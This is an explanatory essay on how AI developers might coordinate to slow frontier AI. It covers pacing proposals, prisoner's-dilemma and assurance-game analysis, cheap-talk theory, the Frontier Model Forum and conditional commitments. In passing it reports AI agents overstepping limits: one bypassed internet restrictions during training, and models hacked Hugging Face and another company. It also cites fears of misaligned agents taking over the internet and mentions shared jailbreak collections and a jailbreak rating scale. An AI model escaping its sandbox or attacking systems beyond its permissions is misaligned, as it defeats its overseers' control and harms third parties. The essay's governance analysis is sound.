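# Joint oversight bodies among AI developers: consultation and binding commitments

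## Why AI developers want to coordinate and why it is hard

A joint oversight body among AI developers is a standing organisation through which several companies or states set, check or apply shared safety rules for the AI systems they build. Its natural members are the frontier developers, the companies and state projects that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. In the United States, the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimates that only a few months usually separate the American frontier developers from one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a sceptical news digest.

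A joint body can host standing consultation, meaning regular talks that leave each member free to decide for itself. Members can also use it to make commitments, promising to act or refrain from acting if a stated condition is met. Many leaders of AI developers say that developers should slow down. Whether developers need consultation or commitments depends on what has kept them from doing so.

### What pacing means

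Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026) described it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as companies taking adequate time to align their models (make them behave as people intend) and safeguard them, while outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same distinction in a September 2026 post, which the Free Press Journal reported in *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He wrote that pacing does not mean stopping, but it does mean accepting slower progress than a company could otherwise make, because safety checks have real costs.

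In a pause, one or all developers stop training for a time, while a ban forbids a class of systems by law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first. Others think pacing is far too weak. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

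The case for pacing now rather than later rests largely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems are used to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. If each generation of models shortens the work of making the next, people have less time to study each model just as the models become harder to understand. This already happens in a limited form. Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80% of the code that the company merges into its systems, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that AI made meaningful design contributions to his company's 2026 models, according to the Hindustan Times in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Amodei thinks today's AI cannot yet build its successor without human involvement but may be able to soon. To slow this process, he proposes a waiting period. Anthropic now keeps any newly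 trained model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, with an exception for safety work, and he wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

The Internet Governance Project, in *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), disputes the premise that self-improving software leads to an autonomous, all-powerful system. It points out that Anthropic concedes that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

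### July to November 2026

The idea of slowing down together moved from outside critics to the heads of the companies within about four months.

- 28 July: employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Next Web, in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, gave the number of signers at launch; Willison, a programmer who keeps a weblog, soon put it at 1,324, with Amodei and Pachocki among them.
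- 19 August: Altman said that OpenAI had paused some of its frontier reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. The whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, he added, but OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", as The Tribune reported in *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.
- 11 September: news emerged that Altman had talked to his staff about a voluntary slowdown together with rival companies. Agreement might be hard to reach, warned Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.
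- Mid-September: Amodei published his first essay. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, and Altman said that OpenAI too would admit independent evaluators, according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. President Trump said no to a slowdown.
- Late September: OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October.
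- 30 November: Amodei published his second essay, with an outline for legislation, and disclosed that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed within hours with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a call for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities.

The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated research, but they did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Their reason was that every company and every country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", as they wrote in the letter, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

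Amodei's first essay went further and proposed three steps, which he did not think had to happen strictly in order. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. This is the only step a company can take alone, and Anthropic committed to it immediately, whatever its rivals did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these measures raise legal difficulties and need government support. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

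### Two games

Game theory helps explain why a developer might want everyone to slow down and still not slow down itself. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each either race, training and releasing models as fast as possible, or hold back. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented and run from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

In the prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome for each developer is to race while the other holds back:

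| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer B holds back, developer A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. So A races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, and each gets 2, when each would have got 3 if both had held back.

In the assurance game, the two highest payoffs change places:

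| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A does best by doing whatever B does, so both holding back and both racing are stable outcomes. Two developers who would each prefer that both hold back can still get stuck racing, because neither wants to be the only one that slowed.

Talk alone can change A's choice in the assurance game but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A thinks that B will hold back with probability p. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back gives A an average of 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, and racing gives 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p. Racing is better by exactly 1 at every value of p, so even if A is certain that B will hold back, A races and gets 4. Only a change in the payoffs helps, such as a penalty larger than 1 for breaking a promise to hold back. In the assurance game, holding back gives 1 + 3p and racing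 gives 2 + p, so holding back is better once p passes one half. A conversation that raises A's estimate of p from 40% to 60% therefore leads A to hold back without any penalty.

Even in that case, talk may fail. A developer that plans to race still gains if its rival holds back (3 instead of 2), so it has a motive to promise restraint falsely, and the rival knows this. The threshold also rises with the harm from being left behind. If the payoff for holding back alone is −4 instead of 1, A needs to be about 86% sure that B will hold back before it does the same. Competitors will find it hard to build that much confidence through talk alone, which is why the ability to check on one another matters even to developers that sincerely want the same thing.

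### OpenAI's September pause

In September 2026, OpenAI unilaterally paused training of its most capable models. On 20 September, an agent in a training run had bypassed the company's internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences with further attacks, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Training resumed on 1 October.

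In their post of 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause had hurt OpenAI's competitive position. They gave it as an example of the safety decisions that OpenAI has to make without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) relays the passage in Greek. In the terms of the tables, OpenAI was choosing with very little idea of p. Its rivals knew little more. OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so a competitor willing to hold back for exactly as long as OpenAI did seems to have had no public notice for three weeks that the pause was over.

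The pause does not fit either table neatly. In both games, a developer that expects its rivals to race should race too, yet OpenAI stopped. This was probably because its own systems had just failed in a way that endangered OpenAI itself, which made a short stop worthwhile whatever anyone else did. OpenAI also set its own conditions for ending the pause, a repair and a round of tests, and neither depended on another company. The restart came eleven days after the incident, so the episode does not show that OpenAI would bear a year-long slowdown alone.

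Anthropic's delay is a somewhat harder test because Amodei says no safety or security incident prompted it. He called the delay "very substantial" because six weeks is close to half of a three-month lead.

### Which game the developers are in

Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), called the developers' position a classic prisoner's dilemma. That may be right, but it assumes that a developer would still prefer to race even if it were certain that its rivals would hold back. Let g be what the developer would gain by racing in that case, and d the extra harm it should expect to suffer itself through an accident, a loss of control or a public backlash. The developer is in a prisoner's dilemma if g is larger than d, but if d is larger it is in an assurance game, where it prefers to hold back as long as its rivals do.

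People disagree about both quantities. The gain is large; Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the US stock market now depends on expectations about AI. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that anyone who grants that humanity's survival might require restraint, and still opposes having the option, is in effect planning to die in that case. A reader who finds such scenarios realistic will think d is larger than almost any commercial gain. *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026), an opinion column in The Blaze, recalls that OpenAI withheld the full version of its model GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was its research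 director, over dangers that turned out to be minor. On that view, d is small and developers have strong reason to race.

A chief executive's call for everyone to slow down does not show whether developers are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, because in both games each developer prefers joint restraint to a joint race. The remedies that executives ask for are better evidence. Altman has said that developers need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before they begin to coordinate, and in November he complained that companies don't understand one another's practices well enough, as Business Today reported in *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. These remarks suggest he thinks developers lack information, as they do in an assurance game. Amodei wants companies to set standards voluntarily while laws are pending, but he also wants Congress to impose a speed limit, which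 would be the remedy for a prisoner's dilemma. He does not want American companies to slow down alone while Chinese developers remain free to advance, according to The Indian Express.

Developers' conduct since September somewhat supports the more pessimistic reading. The Washington Post found that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing more advanced models after their leaders had called for a slower pace, as relayed by The Tribune in *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. In the autumn, Altman described to his employees three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information, in *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, expected that he would struggle to get all the frontier developers to agree. This evidence is not decisive, because developers stuck in the bad outcome of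 an assurance game would behave the same way.

The developers may rank the possible outcomes differently. If A would hold back only if B did too, but B would race regardless, A's best reply is to race, and both end up racing. With five or six developers, a single one that puts g above d can undo the others' restraint if its lead would hurt them enough.

### Whether competition already rewards care

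Competition can also push companies toward responsible practices. Amodei has long argued for a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts such a practice and market forces push the others to copy it. For example, when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few of these messages, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

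The argument can be expressed in the first table by adding a reward r to a developer's payoff whenever it holds back. If r is above 1, holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does, and developers don't need a joint body. If r is below 1, the dilemma remains. The size of r depends on how much recruits and customers reward care, which probably varies with the kind of care. A job applicant can see that a company publishes risk reports or admits outside evaluators. Slower progress would probably earn less reward, because it leaves the company with a weaker product, and the customers who value safety also compare models.

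Amodei calls the race to the bottom "very real" and does not claim that the reward is large enough. He concedes that his strategy works best for the leading company, although being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi responds to that concession by arguing that a company that races to set an example leads its rivals to race too, which is not worth it if the example falls short of what safety requires.

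Altman and Brockman defend competition on different grounds, writing that it gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. The same post asks for shared standards. Critics of pacing turn the concern about concentrated power against the developers. The column in The Blaze argues that large firms can absorb compliance costs and shape common standards more easily than newcomers can, so a coordinated slowdown may end up protecting the companies that proposed it. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made the same complaint about Amodei's second essay, and also objected that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

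## What consultation can achieve without commitments

Altman complained in November that AI companies don't understand one another's practices well enough. Consultation might fix that without binding commitments. How much it helps depends on what the companies disclose and whether they disclose it before making their decisions.

### What counts as consultation

A developer consults others about a decision if it raises it while it can still change its mind, gives them enough information and time to form an opinion, considers what they say, and then decides for itself. English courts hold public authorities to a similar test, known as the Gunning principles after a 1985 case about school closures in London.

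People often use the word for other kinds of exchange. Suppose a developer is planning its largest training run so far:

| | What the developer does | Who decides about the run |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tells the others that it has started the run or is about to | The developer |
| Information exchange | Swaps knowledge with the others, such as ways of testing large models, without raising the run | The developer |
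| Consultation | Describes the plan while it is still open and considers their replies | The developer |
| Negotiation | Offers to delay or shrink the run if the others do something in return | All of them, if they reach a deal |
| Consent | Asks for permission and cannot start without it | The others |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that several developers run together. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing, which it describes as continuous and mutual, from incident reporting. Incident reporting is a kind of notification, because it usually runs one way, from a company to an authority, after an event that meets a set definition.

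The mildest form of consultation only requires a developer to listen to the others. A stricter rule would make it answer their objections in writing, and a still stricter one would make it wait, say, 30 days before acting. In every case the developer still makes the decision, though it finds a good objection harder to ignore. If the others can block the decision, the developer needs their consent, which goes beyond consultation. An arbitration tribunal made this distinction in 1957, after Spain objected to a French plan to divert water from Lake Lanoux in the Pyrenees. The tribunal held that France had to consult Spain and weigh its interests in good faith, but did not need Spain's agreement.

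Developers that meet every month without disclosing anything have a channel for consultation, but they are not consulting, because none of them has put a decision before the others. A developer that describes its plan, listens to objections and goes ahead anyway has consulted more than they have. The channel still has some value, since each company will know whom to call in an emergency. But outsiders learn very little from the number of meetings a body reports.

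A harder case to classify is a rule that every member must consult the others before a training run above a certain size, but need not follow their advice. The members have made a commitment, but only to consult. The rule could still change what developers do, because in the assurance game a developer holds back only if it thinks its rival probably will too. If every member must consult before a large run, the absence of a consultation is some evidence that no member is about to start one, though the strength of that evidence depends on how reliably members comply. Without such a rule, a developer may learn about a rival's run only when the finished model comes out.

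### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, does not bind the sender and cannot be checked. *Cheap Talk* (1996), a survey of the theory by Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin, explains that such messages can still change what people do and describes two properties that make a statement of intent believable. A statement is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has reason to follow through. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants to be believed only when intending to follow through.

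In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer's statement that it will hold back is neither self-committing nor self-signalling. If the rival believes it and holds back, the developer does best by racing. In the assurance game, the statement is self-committing, because a developer does best by holding back if its rival does. But it is not self-signalling, because a developer that plans to race also wants its rival to believe it will hold back.

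Robert Aumann argued in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that talking does not help players become confident enough in each other to cooperate. In his example, two players get 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. Cooperating is therefore the better choice only for a player who is more than 87.5% sure that the other will cooperate. Aumann reasoned that talking cannot provide this confidence because each player wants the other to cooperate, whatever it plans to do itself. A player who means to defect will urge cooperation just as much as one who doesn't, so the listener learns nothing from the urging.

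The argument is logically sound, but Farrell and Rabin suspected that people in this position would often cooperate after talking. Gary Charness tested this in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000). Pairs reached the better outcome more often when the sender had to write a message before choosing an action than when the sender chose first. People who have not yet decided seem to use the message to settle on a plan, while people who have decided use it to influence the other player, who seems to know this. This is a reason for AI developers to discuss a training run before any of them has committed money to it.

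Consultation works best when no participant gains by misleading the others. If a racing developer gained nothing from its rival's restraint, it would have no reason to promise restraint falsely, and its rival could believe the promise. This condition seldom holds for the pace of development, because a company that races nearly always gains if its rivals slow down. It holds more often for technical conventions. For example, if developers want a common scale for rating security flaws, a company has little to gain by announcing one scale and using another.

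The messages so far have been about intentions, but developers would also tell one another facts, such as how dangerous a new kind of model is. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), worked out how much a listener can learn from a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from its own. Suppose the danger is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Rivals will take as much care as they think the danger warrants, but the developer reporting it wants them to take 0.1 more, because extra care slows them down. If they believed its exact figures, it would add 0.1 to each one, so they can't believe them.

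A vaguer report can still be honest. Suppose the developer reports "low" for any danger under 0.3 and "high" for anything above. The rivals respond to "low" with a care level of 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the true danger is 0.3, the developer wants a care level of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. It prefers the response to "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and the response to "high" when it is above, so it has no reason to lie. But if it wanted its rivals' care level to exceed the true danger by 0.25 or more, they would learn nothing even from a two-word report. Rivals with similar interests can therefore expect honest but vague reports from one another, and the reports get vaguer as their interests diverge.

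A developer doesn't need to trust another developer's message if it can check the message itself. For example, if one developer sends another a prompt that works as a jailbreak (a technique for getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent), the recipient can try it on its own model within minutes. A claim to have delayed a model for safety reasons is much harder to check.

### What happens when people talk

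If this theory were the whole story, talk would do nothing in a prisoner's dilemma. Experiments show that it does a great deal.

Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner reported a well-known series of experiments in *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992), whose title alludes to Thomas Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are but words. They put students in groups of eight. In each round, every student divided 25 tokens between a safe investment, which paid 5 points per token, and a shared one, which paid 23 − 0.25X points per token, where X was the number of tokens the whole group had put there. Each extra token in the shared investment lowered the return on every token in it.

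If the group puts in X tokens in total, its gain over the safe investment is X(18 − 0.25X) points, which peaks at 324 when X is 36. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the group does worse if each student maximises their own earnings. Each then puts in 8 tokens, for a total of 64, and the gain falls to 128 points, about 40% of the maximum.

Some groups could talk face to face, either once or repeatedly between rounds. They could not enforce what they agreed, and they learned only the group's total, so nobody could see who had broken a plan. In other groups, students could see what each of the others had invested and could pay a fee to fine someone. The researchers measured what share of the maximum gain each arrangement produced:

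| Arrangement | Before fees and fines | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21% | – |
| One discussion | 55% | – |
| Repeated discussion | 73% | – |
| Fines without discussion | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, with fines imposed by the researchers | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, in which the group chose to have fines | 93% | 90% |

Groups that could only talk did far better than groups that could only impose fines. Students with only fines spent heavily on punishing one another, sometimes in revenge, and lost most of their gains. The groups that did best talked and then adopted their own system of fines. They may have been more cooperative to begin with, because groups that had the same choice but rejected fines reached only 56%.

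In *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010), Daniel Balliet pooled 45 comparisons from the wider literature and found that communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average participant who could talk was more cooperative than about 84% of those who couldn't. Talking face to face had a much larger effect (1.21) than written messages (0.46). The effect of communication was stronger in larger groups, which is mildly encouraging for a body with more than two members.

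The students used their discussion time to agree how many tokens each would invest, and then relied on one another's word. These results are therefore better evidence for unenforced promises than for consultation in which everyone keeps their options open. *Explaining Discussion-Induced Cooperation* (1988), by John Orbell, Alphons van de Kragt and Robyn Dawes, reports related experiments in which promises went with higher cooperation only in groups where every member had made one. If the same holds for AI developers, one that refuses to promise may remove much of the effect.

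AI companies are in a very different position from these students. Each student knew the exact payoff formula and learned the group's total after every round, while developers disagree about how much danger they are in and can't see how much computing power their rivals are using. Developers' plans are also trade secrets, whereas the students could state theirs without giving anything away. Finally, the students decided for themselves, but an executive who is moved by a frank conversation still has to persuade a board and investors who weren't part of it.

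The effect of discussion also seems to depend on the stakes. When Ostrom and her colleagues gave each student 10 tokens instead of 25, repeated discussion brought groups very close to the maximum. With 25, one person could do more damage by breaking the plan, and groups reached only 73% of it. For a developer, breaking a shared plan can be worth billions of dollars. But companies deal with one another for years rather than for an afternoon, so a broken promise can do them more harm later. The size of the effect in the laboratory is therefore almost no guide to its size among companies.

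### The Frontier Model Forum

American developers can already consult one another through the Frontier Model Forum. According to the Forum's own chronology, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, listed the same six members when he testified to a House subcommittee in June 2026. Neither Musk's xAI nor any Chinese developer is among them. The Forum's *Our mission* explains that the members fund it and their representatives make up its board.

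The Frontier Model Forum is a small organisation, with revenue of $3 million in the 2025 fiscal year according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Most of the board members listed in the report work on policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. They can probably explain their employers' positions well, but it is unlikely that any of them could agree to postpone a training run.

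To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can build frontier models and that it has a process for reviewing their safety. The Forum's *Membership* requires a process that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment", but the Forum does not specify when a member must delay or suspend a release.

In March 2025, after about a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers, all the members signed an agreement to share information. It is voluntary and covers three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out:

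- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt training data;
- threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to improve their tests or to train a model to resist a known attack.

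The members have used the agreement to share security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, among other things, according to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. In May, the Forum credited the first year of sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gave no figures and no examples of a model that a company had changed or held back. The full agreement is not public, as a contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how members would enforce it.

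The Forum has achieved more on shared methods. In May 2025 it published a brief on what it called an emerging industry consensus about when a model's biological abilities call for stronger safeguards. Through the AI Safety Fund, which the founding members set up with several philanthropists, it has helped pay for tests that any developer can use. One of them has 322 questions on troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Common tests also matter for commitments, because developers who want to promise to stop at a certain level of danger need to measure that danger in the same way.

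*Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents the Frontier Model Forum's newest project, a scale for rating jailbreaks that could help hackers. Assessors score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, and how easy it is to find and to use. Each score runs from 0 to 3, and the scores combine into a rating from low to critical, as Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then. Consultation can solve this kind of problem because every developer gains if they all rate flaws in the same way.

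The Forum's agreement does not cover pacing. None of its three categories includes planned training runs, release dates or the standards by which a company decides that a model is safe enough. By the definition above, the agreement provides for information exchange rather than consultation. A member may tell the others that its new model has alarming abilities, but it doesn't have to tell them or ask what they think before going on. The agreement cannot require anyone to delay, test or change anything.

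Two incidents from 2026 suggest what this leaves out. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, after Irregular, an outside testing firm, accidentally gave it access to the internet. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that Irregular described this as the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. Meta and Anthropic both belong to the Forum. Meta's breach may have happened before Anthropic discovered its own, in which case no warning could have prevented it. But a mistake in a testing firm's set-up also doesn't fit well into categories written for flaws in models and attacks on them.

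The other episode is OpenAI's September pause. By then OpenAI had belonged to the Forum with Anthropic and Google for more than three years, yet it said it still did not know whether other developers' standards were comparable to its own. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies now plan to launch a separate standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. This suggests they do not think the Forum can do the same work.

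### Delay, cover and collusion

Talks can be slow. The Frontier Model Forum's members needed 20 months from its founding to sign an agreement that only lets them share information, and agreeing on anything that costs them money would presumably take longer. A developer that waits for its rivals' opinion before dealing with a danger makes the danger worse, but consultation doesn't oblige anyone to wait. OpenAI stopped its own training in September without asking its competitors first. Talks can also save time later if they establish who should call whom, and the Forum advises companies to build those relationships before an incident. Another worry, which is harder to answer, is that legislators will hold off because the companies are already talking. It would help to set a deadline after which lawmakers act whether or not the talks have produced anything.

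Critics can also argue that a forum lets a company look careful without changing its behaviour. The Forum's record does not rule this out, since nearly everything known about its results comes from the Forum itself. In its defence, it does not claim to regulate anyone, and it says that it doesn't lobby. It could answer much of the suspicion by publishing how many warnings members sent in a year, how many of the six sent at least one, and how long recipients took to fix the flaw. These figures would reveal no secrets, and they would show the public whether some members receive warnings without sending any.

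The collusion objection is that rivals who meet to discuss safety may end up protecting their profits. One use of the Forum shows how closely these aims can overlap. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using it to share information about Chinese competitors that train cheaper models on the output of American ones, a practice called adversarial distillation. US officials estimate that this costs Silicon Valley's developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The companies therefore have a commercial reason to stop it, but they also have a security reason. Meserole (2026) told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* that the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse it if its makers release it openly.

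The Forum guards against collusion by keeping the subject matter narrow and restricting what recipients may do with the information. These limits are sensible, but they also exclude the subjects that matter most for pacing, such as when companies plan to train and release their next models. Those plans are what competition authorities least want rivals to discuss. Even within the present limits, the law seems unclear, since Meserole asked for clear guidance on which security information companies may share with one another under antitrust and export control rules.

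## Commitments that depend on others or on a threshold

A developer that is willing to go beyond consultation but afraid of slowing down alone can make its commitment conditional. Under a conduct condition, it holds back if the other parties do. Under a capability condition, it stops when a model reaches a specified level of capability unless it can show that its safeguards are good enough.

A condition based on other developers' conduct protects a developer from being the only one to slow down. A condition based on capability does not restrict developers until a model reaches the stated level, so they may find it easier to agree on one early, while none of them knows whose model will reach that level first.

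One promise can contain both. Suppose a developer says that it won't train a model beyond level X until an outside assessor has approved its safeguards, as long as at least three other large developers keep the same promise. This restricts the developer in only one of six situations:

| | At least three others keep the promise | Fewer than three do |
|---|---|---|
| Model below level X | Free to continue | Free to continue |
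| Model at level X, safeguards approved | Free to continue | Free to continue |
| Model at level X, safeguards not approved | Must stop | Free to continue |

Each extra condition makes a promise safer to give and easier to escape.

### Three developers

Suppose developers A, B and C will each hold back if at least k of the other two do, where k can differ from one developer to another.

If each developer will hold back only when both of the others do, k is (2, 2, 2). When all three are holding back, each sees the other two doing so and continues to hold back, but when all three are racing, each sees nobody holding back and keeps racing. Both outcomes are consistent with the developers' promises, so the promises alone don't determine which one occurs.

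Now suppose that k is (0, 1, 2) for developers A, B and C. A holds back regardless of what the others do. B holds back if at least one other developer does, so it follows A. C holds back only if both of the others do, so it follows A and B. All three therefore hold back, and they can't get stuck racing because A won't race.

Small changes to these numbers matter a great deal:

| What A, B and C require | Stable outcomes |
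|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | All hold back, or none does |
| 1, 1, 2 | All hold back, or none does |
| 0, 2, 2 | All hold back, or only A does |
| 0, 1, 2 | All hold back |

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described the same pattern in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his example, one person in a crowd of 100 will riot unprompted, a second will join if one person is rioting, a third if two are, and so on until all 100 riot. If the second person needs to see two rioters instead of one, only the first person riots, although the crowd is almost identical.

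A developer that commits unilaterally can prompt another to follow if that other developer was waiting for just one to commit. If all the others were waiting for two, none will follow, and the first developer carries the burden alone. Outsiders can't easily tell in advance which will happen, and the developers may not be able to either.

So far, developers have followed each other's first steps on openness. Altman soon matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, and after OpenAI published a measure of its models' progress in November, Microsoft published a comparable figure. First steps on slowing down have had less visible effect. Google kept releasing frontier models after OpenAI's September pause. Developers probably have a higher k for slowing down than for disclosure, because they give up more by slowing down alone than by disclosing alone.

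A joint oversight body could get all three developers to slow down without any of them having to go first. Each developer would give the body a confidential promise to slow down, stating how many others must do the same. The body would list every developer that made a promise, remove any whose requirement the rest of the list can't meet, and repeat this until nobody else drops out. It would then put the remaining promises into effect at the same time. If each developer requires two others, all three stay on the list. If C makes no promise, A and B drop out too, and neither has slowed down alone. If A and B had each required only one other, their promises would take effect without C.

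### Minimum participation

Many treaties have a minimum-participation clause, which keeps the treaty from taking effect until enough states have ratified it, so a state can ratify early without being bound on its own. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, needed at least 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals.

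The economist Scott Barrett analyses these clauses in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). In an assurance game, they remove the fear of holding back alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, they can in theory also give each developer a reason to hold back. Suppose there are three developers, and each one that holds back gives all three 3 points of safety but loses 5 points itself. A developer that holds back alone ends up with −2. If two hold back, each of them gets 1, and if all three do, each gets 4. But whatever the others do, a developer is 2 points better off racing, so nobody holds back and everyone gets 0. If a clause says that no promise takes effect unless all three sign, each developer's signature decides whether it gets 4 or 0, so each of them signs.

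If C refuses, A and B can stick to the clause and get nothing, or lower the minimum to two and get 1 each. If C expects them to lower it, C does best by refusing, because it can then race and collect 6. Barrett's theory of treaties is largely about this problem, that countries may not carry out a threat that also hurts them. The Montreal Protocol gave countries an extra reason to join by restricting trade with those that stayed out.

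A demanding minimum also gives power to whoever is needed to reach it. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases required 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with about 36%, rejected it in 2001. That left about 64%, including Russia's 17%, so the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, after the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. The treaty banning all nuclear tests is stricter, because 44 named states must ratify it. It opened for signature in 1996 and has never taken effect, partly because the United States and China have signed but not ratified it.

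An AI body would face the same choice. If it counted only the number of members, several weak developers could bring an agreement into effect without the strongest one. If it counted members' share of computing power, as the Montreal and Kyoto clauses counted consumption and emissions, the largest developers would each have close to a veto.

In *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision in Dynamic Settings* (2018), Andreas Reischmann and Jörg Oechssler tested conditional offers in a laboratory. Each participant stated how many people in total would have to contribute to a shared good for them to contribute too. The mechanism then collected contributions from the people whose conditions were met. Groups that used it contributed significantly more than groups whose members simply chose whether to contribute.

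Their participants played repeatedly, which helps with C's refusal. In the example above, A and B could respond by insisting on three members in the next round. Each would lose 1 point per round until C gave in, then gain 3 extra points in every round after that. With only one round, they would have no reason to insist.

The experiment did not test whether participants would keep their promises, an important omission because a developer that has promised to hold back can still start a training run. The mechanism carried out the offers automatically, so participants could not make an offer, see the others contribute and then keep their own money.

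### Clauses that companies have written

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger for the commitment might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

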